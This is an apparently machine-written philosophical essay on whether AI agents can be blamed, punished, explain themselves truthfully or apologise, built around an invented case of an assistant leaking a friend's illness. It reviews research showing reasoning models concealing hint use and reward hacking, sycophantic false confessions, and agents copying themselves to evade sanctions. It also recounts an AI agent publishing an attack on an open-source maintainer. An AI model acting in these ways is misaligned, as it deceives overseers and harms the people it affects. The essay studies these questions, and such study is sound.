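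Punishment is less closely tied to suffering than this suggests. A homeless man who breaks a window in January to spend a month in a warm cell is still serving a sentence, though he is glad of it. Sparrow could answer that prison is a hardship for almost everyone, and that the man could suffer from some other penalty. One might also understand hardship as a setback to an agent's goals, whether or not the agent feels it. Dismantling the aircraft would frustrate its goals. Whether that is bad for the aircraft depends on whether anything can be bad for a being with no experiences. Philosophers who think a good life consists in getting what one wants may well answer differently from those who think it consists in feeling good.

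Some philosophers deny that anyone deserves to suffer. Gogoshin thinks the urge to retaliate is morally suspect, even though acting on it has proven physiological benefits for the avenger. If she is right, a machine's inability to suffer for its wrongs doesn't count against its being accountable, because accountable people don't owe suffering either. Sparrow's argument works only for those who think an accountable wrongdoer must be able to get what he deserves.

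Punishment also expresses condemnation, as Joel Feinberg pointed out in 1965. When a state punishes one of its officials for shooting a foreign airman, it disowns the act. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) considers whether people could punish AI for this purpose, and suggests that even "shouting into the void" might help to satisfy victims. Punishing an AI would also show developers what standards the public expects. Feinberg noted, however, that punishing one suspect tends to clear the others. If the company announced that it had deleted the disloyal assistant, the guests might feel that someone had taken Tom's side, but they might also stop asking why the company had sold Ruth a program that read her letters so carelessly.

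### Having something to lose

A penalty can be useful even if nobody deserves it, provided that it deters. Suppose an agent gains *G* by breaking a rule, and risks a penalty of size *F* with probability *p*. Let *w* be the weight it gives to losses of that kind. On a simple model, the penalty deters it if:

*w* × *p* × *F* > *G*

Suppose the guests' attention is worth 10 to Ruth's brother, and losing Tom's trust would be a loss of 50. If he minds this loss fully (*w* = 1) and there is a 60% chance that Tom will find out, the expected loss is 30, which is more than 10, so he will keep quiet. If *w* is zero, the expected loss is zero however large the penalty is.

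*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that today's agents are in roughly this position, since they don't value money or freedom by default and may not be sensitive to a bad reputation. An assistant may write as if a threat alarms it, but this is poor evidence that it has anything at stake, just as a fluent apology would be.

Developers could try to raise *w*, but *Governing AI Agents* warns that this could backfire. An agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user whenever it paid a bill. One that cared about its own freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off, which is one of the main ways to stop it when it goes wrong. Giving a machine a real aversion to punishment might also mean making it able to suffer. *Till I can get my satisfaction* mentions an experiment in which people hesitated to turn off a social robot only when it objected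 and said it was afraid of the dark. If the fear were real, they would have been right to hesitate, and it would be strange to give a machine the capacity to suffer mainly so that we could threaten it.

### Does blame train behaviour or judgement?

Gogoshin thinks that arguments like these set a standard for machines that many people don't meet. Her own argument starts from what praise and blame actually do:

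1. To be morally responsible is to have the capacity that our practices of praise and blame look for and cultivate.
2. That capacity is reliable behaviour in line with moral norms, and not acting for moral reasons.
3. Some robots could reliably behave in line with moral norms.
4. So some robots could be morally responsible, and members of the moral community.

She supports the second premise by pointing out that we can't observe other people's reasons. We usually ask for them only when something has gone wrong, and the answers tend to be justifications made up afterwards. If Ruth's sister keeps Tom's secret just to impress her friends, nobody questions her. By not blaming her, people encourage what she did exactly as they would if she had done it for Tom.

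Gogoshin also doubts that blame can teach an adult wrongdoer why his act was wrong, because he normally knew already. She describes a man who has promised to help a friend move but stays in a sports bar to see the end of a match. When his friend finds out and resents it, the man acquires new obligations, such as apologising. But breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out or never minded. She thinks the resentment adds only a sting, and the man may do better next time simply to avoid it. He may even think less about his promise because he is so worried about embarrassment. Habits formed in this way persist when nobody is watching, so in her view people are "programming one another".

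A robot wouldn't need to feel the sting of blame or punishment, because engineers could design it to comply. Gogoshin doesn't think this disqualifies it. She agrees with Wolf that a person who is incapable of cruelty still deserves praise for being kind.

The second premise is doubtful because people can judge things they cannot see. A jury, for example, may have to decide whether a defendant had a motive, though it cannot observe one. Suppose Ruth's brother told the guests because he had misheard Tom and thought Tom wanted them to know. Once Tom learns this, most of his resentment should fade, although the brother said the same words to the same people. Our practices evidently respond to motives, even if we often misjudge them.

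Blame may also train people's sensitivity to moral reasons, as well as their behaviour. In *Building Better Beings* (2013), Manuel Vargas argues that our practices of holding each other responsible are justified because, over time, they make us better at recognising moral considerations and acting on them. Victoria McGeer argues in "Scaffolding agency" (2019) that people's sensitivity to reasons depends on continuing support from others, and that blame provides some of this support. By treating the brother as someone who could have done better, Tom may help him become able to do better.

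Tom might tell the brother, for example, that one of the guests mentioned the chemotherapy to his employer before he had decided what to say at work. The brother knew that illness was private but had never thought about why that mattered so much. If he is then more careful with the news of a friend's pregnancy, which nobody has ever scolded him about, he seems to have learned why such news should be kept private, and not just to avoid what he was scolded for.

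Gogoshin accepts that blame is necessary for moral development. But blame gives a reason and hurts at the same time, so nobody can be sure which of the two changed the brother, and some people learn from blame only to hide things better. The parents in Haifa may even have lost a moral reason when the day-care centres began to fine them. This shows that blame is an unreliable way to teach reasons, but not that it teaches only behaviour, and McGeer and Vargas don't need it to succeed every time.

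Her first premise has an awkward consequence. Gogoshin says that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity for responsible agency, even though everybody treats them as having it. A man who had lied to his friends for twenty years would then not be responsible for his latest lie, but an honest woman would be responsible for her first. This is Watson's problem about Harris, extended from murderers to ordinary liars. Ruth's assistant would likewise be responsible for betraying Tom if it nearly always kept secrets, but not if it betrayed people every week.

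Gogoshin leaves the third premise largely to engineers, though self-driving cars give her some encouragement. Nguyen and colleagues tested some models whose behavior a paragraph of instructions could reverse. Such a model might behave well for years as long as nobody wrote that paragraph, but we mean more than this when we call a person reliable.

### Is retraining a kind of blame?

McGeer and Vargas hold that responsible agents are those who respond to blame in the right way. Gogoshin observes that, on such a view, robots designed to respond adequately could count as fully responsible. For instance, a robot might learn by reinforcement, so that people's anger made it less likely to repeat what it had done. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) similarly describes a sanction as corrective feedback that an agent can learn from, and as a signal to other agents about what is forbidden.

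But this sounds like what Strawson called management. Engineers can retrain an assistant after a complaint without resenting it or thinking that it wronged anyone. Darwall adds that the good effects of blaming someone are the wrong kind of reason to blame him. Blaming an innocent man might calm an angry crowd, but it wouldn't make him guilty.

But parents also manage their children, and blame them partly for the effect it has. A better way to tell blame from management is to ask what happens when the complaint is mistaken. Suppose Tom had already told all thirty guests about his illness and forgotten. If he rebukes Ruth's brother, the brother can remind him, and Tom will have to take it back. If the company trains its model on Tom's complaint, the adjustment to the weights works just as well as if the complaint were justified, whether or not the model could detect the mistake.

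A complaint in conversation is closer to blame, since the assistant could respond by politely pointing out Tom's earlier messages to the guests. But developers have found that models trained on people's ratings tend to give way to insistent users even when those users are mistaken, so an assistant's agreement that it did wrong may be worth very little. Retraining would come closer to blame if the company put the complaint to the model and changed the weights only if the model had no good answer, though the company would still decide whether the answer was good.

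Some human upbringing also fails this test. A small child smacked in the kitchen for something her brother did may learn to fear the kitchen as much as if she had done it herself. This is a reason to call the smack bad training, but it doesn't show that retraining a machine is a form of blame.

### What Gogoshin concedes, and Tigard's answer

Gogoshin accepts Dina Babushkina's point that robots lack the psychology to do everything we want from people who have wronged us. They can't be hurt by condemnation or suffer under punishment, and they can't feel guilty, so there is nothing to forgive. Blaming a robot would create a "blame vacuum" and might make it a scapegoat for the people behind it.

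Her first reply, following Smith, is that a person can be responsible for a wrong even when nobody would be right to blame him for it. She also points out that people often can't get satisfaction from each other, for example when the wrongdoer is an addict or has a mental disorder. She would like institutions to support both sides in these cases and to take on obligations that the wrongdoer can't meet. She thinks we could use such institutions for robots too. But she admits that the blame vacuum could cause serious problems unless society first agrees on what robots are for.

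These concessions matter more than she allows. An addict who steals from his sister may feel terribly guilty and understand her demand that he stop and pay her back, but be unable to meet it. A robot of the kind Gogoshin describes might be able to pay her back at once without ever recognizing her demand as a demand. Smith's distinction covers people whom it would be pointless or unkind to blame on some occasion, but it is hard to see how it could cover an agent that no one could ever sensibly blame. Such a robot could be trustworthy and useful to a community without being accountable to anyone in it.

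In "Artificial Moral Responsibility" (2021), Daniel Tigard instead adopts Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility, which depend on an agent's character, judgement and regard for others. As Gogoshin explains Tigard's view, a machine with one of these features would be responsible in that respect, whatever else it lacked. We could then criticise the character of Ruth's assistant even if it had shown no attitude towards Tom that could deserve his anger.

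This describes the assistant better than a plain yes or no. It is also a modest conclusion, because someone can doubt that machines can be accountable and still accept that they have tendencies. Tollon (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, rejects even this, arguing that the objective attitude is appropriate towards agent-like AI in all three senses of responsibility. Tigard seems to have the stronger position on attributability, at least if "character" means only a stable pattern of choices. If it means values that the machine has made its own, his view faces the objection that the values are the company's.

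### Which thing did it?

Even if some machine could be blamed, Tom would still need to know what to blame. According to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), philosophers and lawyers since Locke and earlier have thought that responsibility depends on an identity that lasts. We can fairly punish someone only if he is the person who did it, and we can rely on a promise only if the person who made it will be there to keep it. There are at least three candidates in Ruth's case, and they differ in what a complaint could do to them:

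| | What it contributed to the message | What becomes of Tom's complaint | Whom a penalty would affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | a general tendency to put smooth arrangements first | nothing, unless the company trains on it | everyone who uses the model |
| The agent with its memory | Ruth's instructions, saved notes and access to her mail | it can save a note and consult it next time | mostly Ruth |
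| The single run | the search that found Tom's illness and missed his request | it is lost when the task ends | nobody, since the run is over |

The single run is the most exact answer to who wrote the message, but it no longer exists by the time Tom complains. If the company starts another run so that Tom can tell it what he thinks, he will be talking to something that did not commit the offence and has only read about it.

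Blaming the model instead would address the tendency that produced the message. But thousands of its other runs were arranging parties that evening without betraying anyone, and a penalty would affect all of their users. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses a narrower candidate, a *persona* that the model sustains, which is a set of character traits that appears in many conversations. On this view, if the same indiscreet character appears in a hundred people's mailboxes, it is one mind. The main objection is that the runs are not psychologically connected, since none of them remembers what another did the way the brother remembers telling the guests. If training left a model with only one persona, the persona and the model would again be a single candidate.

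*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* denies that consistent traits are enough for accountability, which seems right. Identical twins may both be gossips, but if one of them reveals a secret, only that twin is accountable for it. The paper suggests that some robots might be easier to identify than language models. The clearest case would be a robot that has its own long-term memory, has no backup copy, and runs on hardware that does all of its thinking and none for any other system.

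In Ruth's case, the agent with its memory is closest to such a robot. It has a history with her, and it can keep a record of Tom's complaint and act on it later. If blame makes sense for any of the candidates, it is probably this one. But the agent's identity is fragile in ways that a person's isn't. Ruth can delete its notes, or copy them into a second assistant, leaving two agents with an equally good claim to have written to the guests. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* points out that an agent under sanction could copy itself and acquire fresh credentials, as the owners of a bankrupt firm sometimes open a new one to escape its debts. This pushes *p* in the deterrence formula towards zero.

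Copying also makes it hard to count wrongdoers. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of an agent that makes seventeen copies of itself. They could count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as eighteen, because each has its own task and memory. The paper separates a "thin" problem, connecting each action to the humans most able to control it, from a "thick" one, telling the AI agents themselves apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes proposals for giving individual runs of a system their own identifiers and logging what they do, though these were still at an early stage. An identifier would help greatly with the thin problem. Tom could use it to learn which run sent the message and that the run was acting for Ruth, but he would need a further argument to show that the assistant now answering him is the one that wronged him.

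## Whether a machine can explain itself truthfully and make amends

Suppose Tom takes his complaint to the agent with its memory, and it still has its notes on the party. He asks why it told thirty people that he was having chemotherapy. If he had asked Ruth's brother, a full answer would have gone through several steps:

1. *Acknowledge the act.* The brother admits that he told the guests.
2. *Give the reasons.* He says what in fact moved him, even if he only wanted attention.
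3. *Accept or contest the charge.* He agrees that he did wrong, or argues that he didn't.
4. *Apologise.* He takes Tom's side against what he did.
5. *Repair.* He asks the guests not to spread the news any further.
6. *Change.* He keeps the next secret.

A language model can write suitable words for the first four steps within seconds, but those words are worth little to Tom unless the reasons it gives are true and the last two steps happen.

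### What kind of explanation, and for whom

Angela Smith, who thinks answerability is the only kind of responsibility, has also explained what people want when they demand reasons. In "Responsibility for Attitudes" (2005) she discusses forgetting a close friend's birthday. Nobody chooses to forget, but the friend can still ask for an answer, because forgetting may show how little the day mattered to the person who forgot. The friend wants a justification, which an account of what caused the lapse wouldn't provide. On Smith's account, the person who forgot must defend the judgement that her conduct expressed, or admit that it was mistaken and give it up. Neither a brain scan of Ruth's brother nor a complete record of the numbers inside the assistant would give Tom a justification.

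But a good justification isn't enough either. If the brother wanted attention and now says he hoped the guests would rally round, he is defending a judgement he never made. Even if Tom refuted it completely, the brother would be just as likely to do the same thing again. So the reasons he gives have to be the ones that made the difference to what he did.

People who run AI systems need explanations themselves, since they can hardly take responsibility for something they don't understand. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, argues that those who use AI are also answerable to the people it affects, whom he calls the "patients" of responsibility, and so owe them reasons. In the example, Ruth can read the assistant's log and the company can inspect the model, but Tom, the person wronged, can do neither.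 Coeckelbergh assumes for this argument that no AI can be responsible, so on his view humans owe Tom the explanation. Tom would still be owed one if the assistant were itself answerable, and the assistant would then have to explain itself to him, not only to its owner.

Most engineers who work on accountability treat a program as something for people to monitor. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) instead ask what a program would need in order to give accounts of its own conduct and demand them from others. It would have to recognise who may question it and about what. Before acting, it would have to consider that someone might call it to account, and decide which information to keep in case they did. The questioning would run much as in Bovens's definition and end in a judgement, though the agent could first point to mitigating circumstances. The judgement can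 lead to a sanction, but also to correcting the error, to compensation, or to a guarantee that it won't happen again. For instance, the agent might receive a new plan to follow.

Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to take more care over goals for which it is accountable, so as to avoid sanctions. That holds only for an agent with something to lose. An agent could also go through the whole process without telling the truth. Cranefield and Oren report from earlier studies that the word "accounts" has long had two meanings. A steward's accounts were financial records, which an auditor checked against clear standards. Officials in ancient Athens gave a different kind of account when they justified their conduct to the assembly ten times a year, aiming to persuade. Ruth's assistant can give both kinds. Its log might show that it opened Tom's letter at 4.10 and wrote to the guests at 4.12,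 and nobody has much reason to doubt this. When it explains *why* it mentioned the chemotherapy, it is justifying its conduct, as the Athenian officials did, and its explanation could be persuasive without being true.

### Whether the stated reasons are the operative ones

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation with what happened inside it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a small Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the answer, another worked out that it must end in 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is how schoolbooks explain addition. The model had learned to describe a different method from the one it used, and nothing in its training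 had forced the two to match.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which ought to help, because the reasons come before the act. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or an answer that had supposedly come from unauthorised access to the system. If a model gave some other answer without the hint and the hinted answer with it, the hint had very probably moved it. The researchers then looked at whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint:

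faithfulness = (switches where the reasoning mentions the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

The researchers also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. Claude scored 25% on average and R1 39%. Claude's unfaithful explanations were longer on average than its faithful ones, and often argued elaborately for the answer the hint had suggested.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained models in six settings where they earned a reward for following a planted hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

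These hints were easy to use, though, because a model can copy a professor's answer without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the exercise later in 2025 with clues that took several steps to decode, and found that the models' written reasoning nearly always showed the decoding. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence when the model needs it to complete the task. Deciding to mention Tom's chemotherapy in an invitation is much more like using the easy hints, because it needs no calculation.

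A model might still be able to inspect itself when asked. Lindsey tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings, and it almost never reported an injection without one. In some cases it reported the injection before the concept had influenced anything it wrote, so it can't have inferred the answer from its own words.

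Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to Tom's question. He inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply to a sentence about a crooked painting, then asked whether it had meant to write that. Normally the model said the word was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into its earlier internal activity, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for choosing it. Its answer about intent evidently depended on some trace of what it had been about to write, so it was more than a fluent guess. A model may therefore be able to tell Tom truthfully that it intended the message, but be wrong about why.

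OpenAI has tried to train models to admit misconduct. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 write a confession after each answer. In it, the model listed the instructions it was supposed to follow, judged whether it had followed each one, and noted anything it was unsure of. The developers rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admitted lowered the reward for its original answer. Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke the rules without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases.

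This number sounds more reassuring than it should, because it also counts the cases in which the model behaved well:

P(breaks a rule and stays silent) = P(breaks a rule) × P(stays silent | breaks a rule)

If a model broke a rule in a fifth of the cases, a result of 4.4% would mean that it failed to confess to 22% of its breaches. Most of the missing confessions seemed to come from confusion rather than deceit, and a model can't confess to a breach it hasn't noticed. An assistant that had overlooked Tom's request for secrecy, for example, would sincerely report that it had fully complied.

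Confessions of this kind cover the first and third steps, what the agent did and whether it was wrong, but they reveal much less about why the agent did it. When Ruth's brother admits that he wanted attention, Tom has some reason to believe him, because the admission makes the brother look worse. OpenAI deliberately removed any such penalty for confessing so that the model would have no motive to lie. This is sensible engineering, but it means that the honesty has to come from the training alone.

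### People make up their reasons too

It would be unfair to hold this against machines if people did no better. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence on how well people explain their own behavior in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977). In one study, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They said they chose it for its knit or sheerness, and none mentioned position. When the interviewer asked whether position could have influenced them, nearly all denied it.

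Nisbett and Wilson thought people answer such questions from common beliefs about what usually causes what. In several studies, outsiders who only heard a description of the situation guessed the same reasons participants gave for their own behavior. The model's explanation that it had carried the 1 seems to have a similar origin. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported a human counterpart to the "bread" experiment in 2005. They asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then, by sleight of hand, handed them the other photograph. Most people didn't notice, and explained why they had preferred the face they had just rejected.

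But shoppers comparing identical stockings have no real reason for preferring one pair, and it matters little if they invent one. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report quite accurately what they are attending to while they work through a problem, and go wrong mainly when asked afterwards about processes they never attended to. METR's result fits this pattern surprisingly well. Ruth's brother might not know why he sat next to a certain guest, but if he had spent the afternoon wondering whether to tell people about Tom, he could probably report some of what he had thought.

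So unreliable self-knowledge can't by itself exclude a machine from being answerable, unless it excludes us as well. But people's explanations also create expectations about what they will do next, even when the explanations are partly invented. Suppose the brother says he spoke because he assumed everyone already knew. Even if this is false, he can be expected to check next time, and if he doesn't, Tom will hold the explanation against him. Victoria McGeer has argued that much of our self-knowledge works like this. We say what we think and want, and then regulate ourselves to make it true.

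One could test a machine for the same thing. Suppose the assistant explains that it mentioned the chemotherapy so that nobody would be offended by the plain food. Ruth could set up the task again with guests who had all asked for plain food themselves. If the assistant still mentioned the chemotherapy, preventing offence wasn't its actual reason. She could also point out that "the cook is trying something simple" would have prevented offence just as well, and see whether the next invitation was different. Smith's account requires this connection between what an agent says in its defence and what it does afterwards. An assistant that starts each task afresh lacks this connection unless something carries the explanation over to the next task.

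### What an apology commits someone to

J. L. Austin pointed out in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that some sentences perform an act instead of describing one. Someone who says "I apologise" in the right circumstances has apologised. If she isn't sorry, the apology is hollow, but she has still made it, and others can hold her to it. The philosopher Nick Smith, in *I Was Wrong* (2008), lists what a complete apology would contain. The offender agrees with the victim about what happened, accepts blame instead of calling it bad luck, names each harm, and endorses the principle she broke. She addresses the victim as someone entitled to an answer, regrets the act and not only its results, makes redress, and doesn't do it again. Few real apologies contain all of this, and none can be complete when the speaker stops talking, because she must still make redress and avoid repeating the offence.

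Pamela Hieronymi argues in "Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness" (2001) that a wrong the offender hasn't taken back stands as a claim that the victim may be treated that way. By apologising, the offender withdraws the claim, and the victim can give up his resentment without conceding that the treatment was acceptable. On this view, the assistant could apologise to Tom only if its message had made such a claim and it could now stand by withdrawing it.

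Most research on robot apologies measures whether people trust the robot again, not whether it explained itself truthfully or made amends. Esther Kox and colleagues (2021) had 66 people carry out a simulated military task with an artificial partner that failed to warn them of a danger. Trust recovered significantly only when the partner's apology expressed regret, and it recovered more when the partner also gave an explanation. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert (2023) tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises with a robot that made three mistakes in a row, and none fully restored trust.

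In an online experiment by Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard (2023), 341 people drove a dying friend to hospital in a simulation while a robot assistant falsely warned them of police ahead. When they arrived, the robot either said only "I am sorry" or admitted that it had lied and apologised, in some cases adding an emotional appeal or an explanation. The bare "I am sorry" repaired trust best, probably because people who didn't know of the lie blamed the false warning on a malfunction. It was also the worst of the apologies, because it left out what the robot had done. A company that optimised its assistant's apologies for users' trust could easily end up with this one.

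An apology is also poor evidence of a fault if the agent apologises for everything. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked several assistants factual questions and then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions it had answered correctly. How much Tom should learn from an admission depends on the ratio

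P(admits fault | at fault) / P(admits fault | not at fault)

Even if Claude 1.3 had admitted every real mistake, the ratio would have been 1/0.98, or about 1.02. If Tom had thought there was a 50% chance that such a model was at fault, its confession would raise his estimate to 50.5%. A friend who admits nine out of ten faults he committed, and one in ten he didn't, gives a ratio of 9, and his confession would raise Tom's estimate from 50% to 90%.

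Developers have retired the models in that study. Giving way is also often correct. When Aaron Fanous and colleagues (2025) challenged three later models' answers to questions in mathematics and medicine, the models changed a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7%. An assistant that never gave way would be worse. But being able to contest a charge is part of answering it, and an agent that drops a sound defence because somebody is cross hasn't considered the charge.

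### The agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026, an agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a change to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project had reserved the task for human newcomers. He writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (AI Incident Database, 2026) that he had found the possible improvement himself and had spent longer writing it up as an exercise than making the change would have taken. The agent searched his record of contributions, published an attack that named him, and linked to it under the rejected change.

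The case is evidence about machines only if a machine was behind the attack. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gave a 75% chance that the agent had acted without instruction or approval, 20% that its human operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5% that there was no agent at all. The Shamblog reports that the agent's account was active day and night for 59 hours, and that the attack came eight hours in. No activity logs from the agent's own machine are public, and the anonymous operator had reasons to play down his part. If the agent did act on its own, what it published afterwards is an unusually full record of a machine answering for a wrong.

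The agent acknowledged the attack at once, as an achievement. Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), a second post on the agent's own site, describes the attack under the heading "Counterattack" and calls it a "takedown". It explains the attack by accusing Shambaugh of hypocrisy for merging his own 25% speed improvement but rejecting the agent's 36% one, and it attributes his decision to "ego and insecurity". Its list of lessons includes that "research is weaponizable" and that one should fight back.

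Another post with the same date reverses this. The copy in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026) begins by admitting that the agent had "crossed a line". It calls the attack personal and unfair, accepts that maintainers have good reasons for their rules, such as the burden of reviewing code, and says the agent should have asked for clarification. Unlike "I'm sorry you were upset", this names a standard and admits that the agent broke it.

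But it describes what the agent should have done without explaining the attack or why the agent went looking through a stranger's history. A few days later, the agent gave a different account in a comment that the Shamblog reproduces. It argued that it could "only operate within the parameters" it had, and that the instruction to stop arguing with maintainers had arrived after the event. It also named itself as its own deployer. Shambaugh found the comment confused and advised against reading much into it.

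The personality file that the operator later published suggests another explanation. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down if it was right, but also not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down was added. He had also been switching between models from several companies, so the model that wrote the apology may not have been the one that wrote the attack. If so, it was explaining another model's conduct using only the files.

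The agent's change of heart is equally hard to interpret. It had one complaint worth making, that Shambaugh had closed its submission because of who sent it and without reviewing the code. There was a good answer to that complaint, but the agent dropped the complaint in its apology without showing that it had weighed it against the answer. The operator says that when the agent reported angry reactions, he told it, "you should act more professional". The apology may have been a response to his message or to the reactions, and a model that gives in to pressure would have written much the same thing either way.

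The apology refers to "a Matplotlib maintainer" and doesn't name Shambaugh, although the attack named him in its title. It also offered him no repair. The attack was still online after the agent apologised for it, so in Hieronymi's terms the agent regretted a claim about Shambaugh but continued to publish it. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* repeats Shambaugh's estimate that about a quarter of the people commenting on the affair took the agent's side.

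Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an essay by a bioethicist, uses the case to argue that an agent can simulate regret but can't truly apologise or repair the damage it does. The claim about repair is too strong. The agent had already deleted and reposted one of its comments that day to fix a broken link to the attack. It could have deleted the attack in the same way, or added a correction at the top, but apparently nothing in its goals or its apology led it to do either.

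It is unclear whether the agent changed. It promised to read projects' policies and to limit its replies to the work. It kept submitting code to other projects, and Shambaugh knew of no further attacks. That is encouraging, but it covers only a few days, and the agent's operator had by then told it to behave.

The operator's answer was not much better. He called the episode a "social experiment", said he had neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand, and apologised to Shambaugh "if" it had harmed him. He didn't explain why he had kept the agent running for six days afterwards. Ars Technica did more to answer for its article about the attack, which had included quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The magazine retracted the article and admitted how the quotations had got there, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility under his own name.

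The agent stopped after Shambaugh asked it to, possibly because he asked. According to its profile, it would cease all activity indefinitely, and Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reported that the operator was deleting the virtual machine it had run on. The agent's working files were the best evidence of which of its explanations, if any, had been true.

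## Whom people blame when a machine does harm, and who should answer

Tom can't easily tell whether the assistant's explanation is true, or whether anything in the assistant could consider his complaint. He may blame the assistant anyway. Experiments suggest that many people would, at least when answering a questionnaire. Some philosophers worry that the humans behind the machine would then escape blame they deserve.

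### Blaming robots, cars and programs

In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues reported two online experiments with 316 people. In their story, a runaway train was about to kill four miners, and either a repairman or a repair robot could switch it to a side track where it would kill one. Participants expected the robot, more than the man, to sacrifice one miner to save four, and they blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing. They blamed the man more for switching the train than for leaving it alone, though they generally thought he was allowed to switch it.

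Awad et al. (2020) studied a more ordinary accident, in which a car kills a pedestrian. The car has a main driver, who steers, and a standby driver, who watches and can take over. Either can be a human or a machine. In one version, the main driver is on a safe course until the standby driver takes over and swerves into the pedestrian. In the other, the main driver is heading for the pedestrian and the standby driver fails to step in. In the first study, 786 Americans each read about one kind of car and rated both drivers from 0 to 100 on how blameworthy they were and how much they had caused the death.

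When only the standby driver made a mistake, that driver got most of the blame, whether human or machine. When both drivers made a mistake, it mattered who they were. An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), gives the averages, with blame and causation combined:

| Main driver and standby driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of standby driver |
|---|---|---|
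| Human and human | 74 | 74 |
| Human and machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine and human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine and machine | 68 | 69 |

Participants blamed a machine 11 to 15 points less when its partner was human than when its partner was another machine, although it had behaved identically. The researchers could not explain the difference. Lower expectations of machines were apparently not the reason, since participants rated human and machine drivers as equally competent.

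The size of the effect is uncertain too. When both drivers were at fault, humans got about 17 points more blame than machines in each of the first two studies, but less than 3 points more in the last, which was by far the largest, with 2,000 participants. If people judge assistants as they judge cars, and Ruth could have read the message before it went out, Tom's friends will blame her at least a little more than her assistant.

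Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, also asked about punishment. They gave 3,315 Americans a story in which a human, a robot or an AI program committed an offence in medicine or war, either alone or under supervision. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants gave the robots and programs an average of 1.48 for responsibility and 1.42 for how much they should be punished, compared with 2.34 and 2.41 for humans. But participants thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done, rating them 0.54 for awareness and humans 1.92.

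On average, participants also doubted that punishing a machine would deter it or give it what it deserved. They did not want machines to own property or have any physical independence, so a court would have nothing to take away. Many therefore wanted a punishment they did not expect to work, though a good number wanted no punishment at all. A smaller survey with a representative sample gave similar results.

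In Lima and colleagues' survey, participants who had more faith in a machine's ability to reform were no keener to punish it (the correlation was −0.02), while those who thought punishment would deter it were somewhat keener (0.34). This is evidence against the researchers' suggestion that people may really want the machine to reform, which they based on participants' belief that machines could learn from their mistakes. Another suggestion, which the survey didn't test, is that people want to punish a machine to show other people that what it did was wrong.

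It is also unclear what people mean when they say on a questionnaire that a machine is to blame. As Awad and colleagues point out, we can say that a forest fire is to blame for driving people from their homes without thinking that anyone should punish it. Participants in their studies blamed the car about as much as they blamed its manufacturer, so some may have meant the manufacturer when they blamed the car. Tom could likewise say "I blame the assistant" and mean only that it caused the trouble, or that its makers ought to be ashamed.

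### Does the machine take the blame for people?

Babushkina worries that robots can serve as scapegoats, because a robot stands between the people who caused a harm and the person who suffered it, and makes their part hard to trace. *Till I can get my satisfaction* connects this with "agency laundering", in which a company hands a decision to a machine and then treats the machine as responsible for it. If the company that sold Ruth her assistant told Tom that "the AI made an error", the statement would be true, but it would leave out the people who decided how carefully to test the assistant.

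The experiments only partly support this worry. In the car study, participants blamed human drivers about as much when they shared control with a machine as when they shared it with another human. In the study by Lima and colleagues, participants held the machine more responsible when it acted autonomously than when somebody supervised it. But they also held the manufacturer and most of the other people involved more responsible, and blamed only the supervisor less.

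However, participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame everyone as much as they liked. In practice, Tom has limited time and patience, and a newspaper has room for only one main headline. An experiment that made people choose whom to pursue might find more scapegoating than these did.

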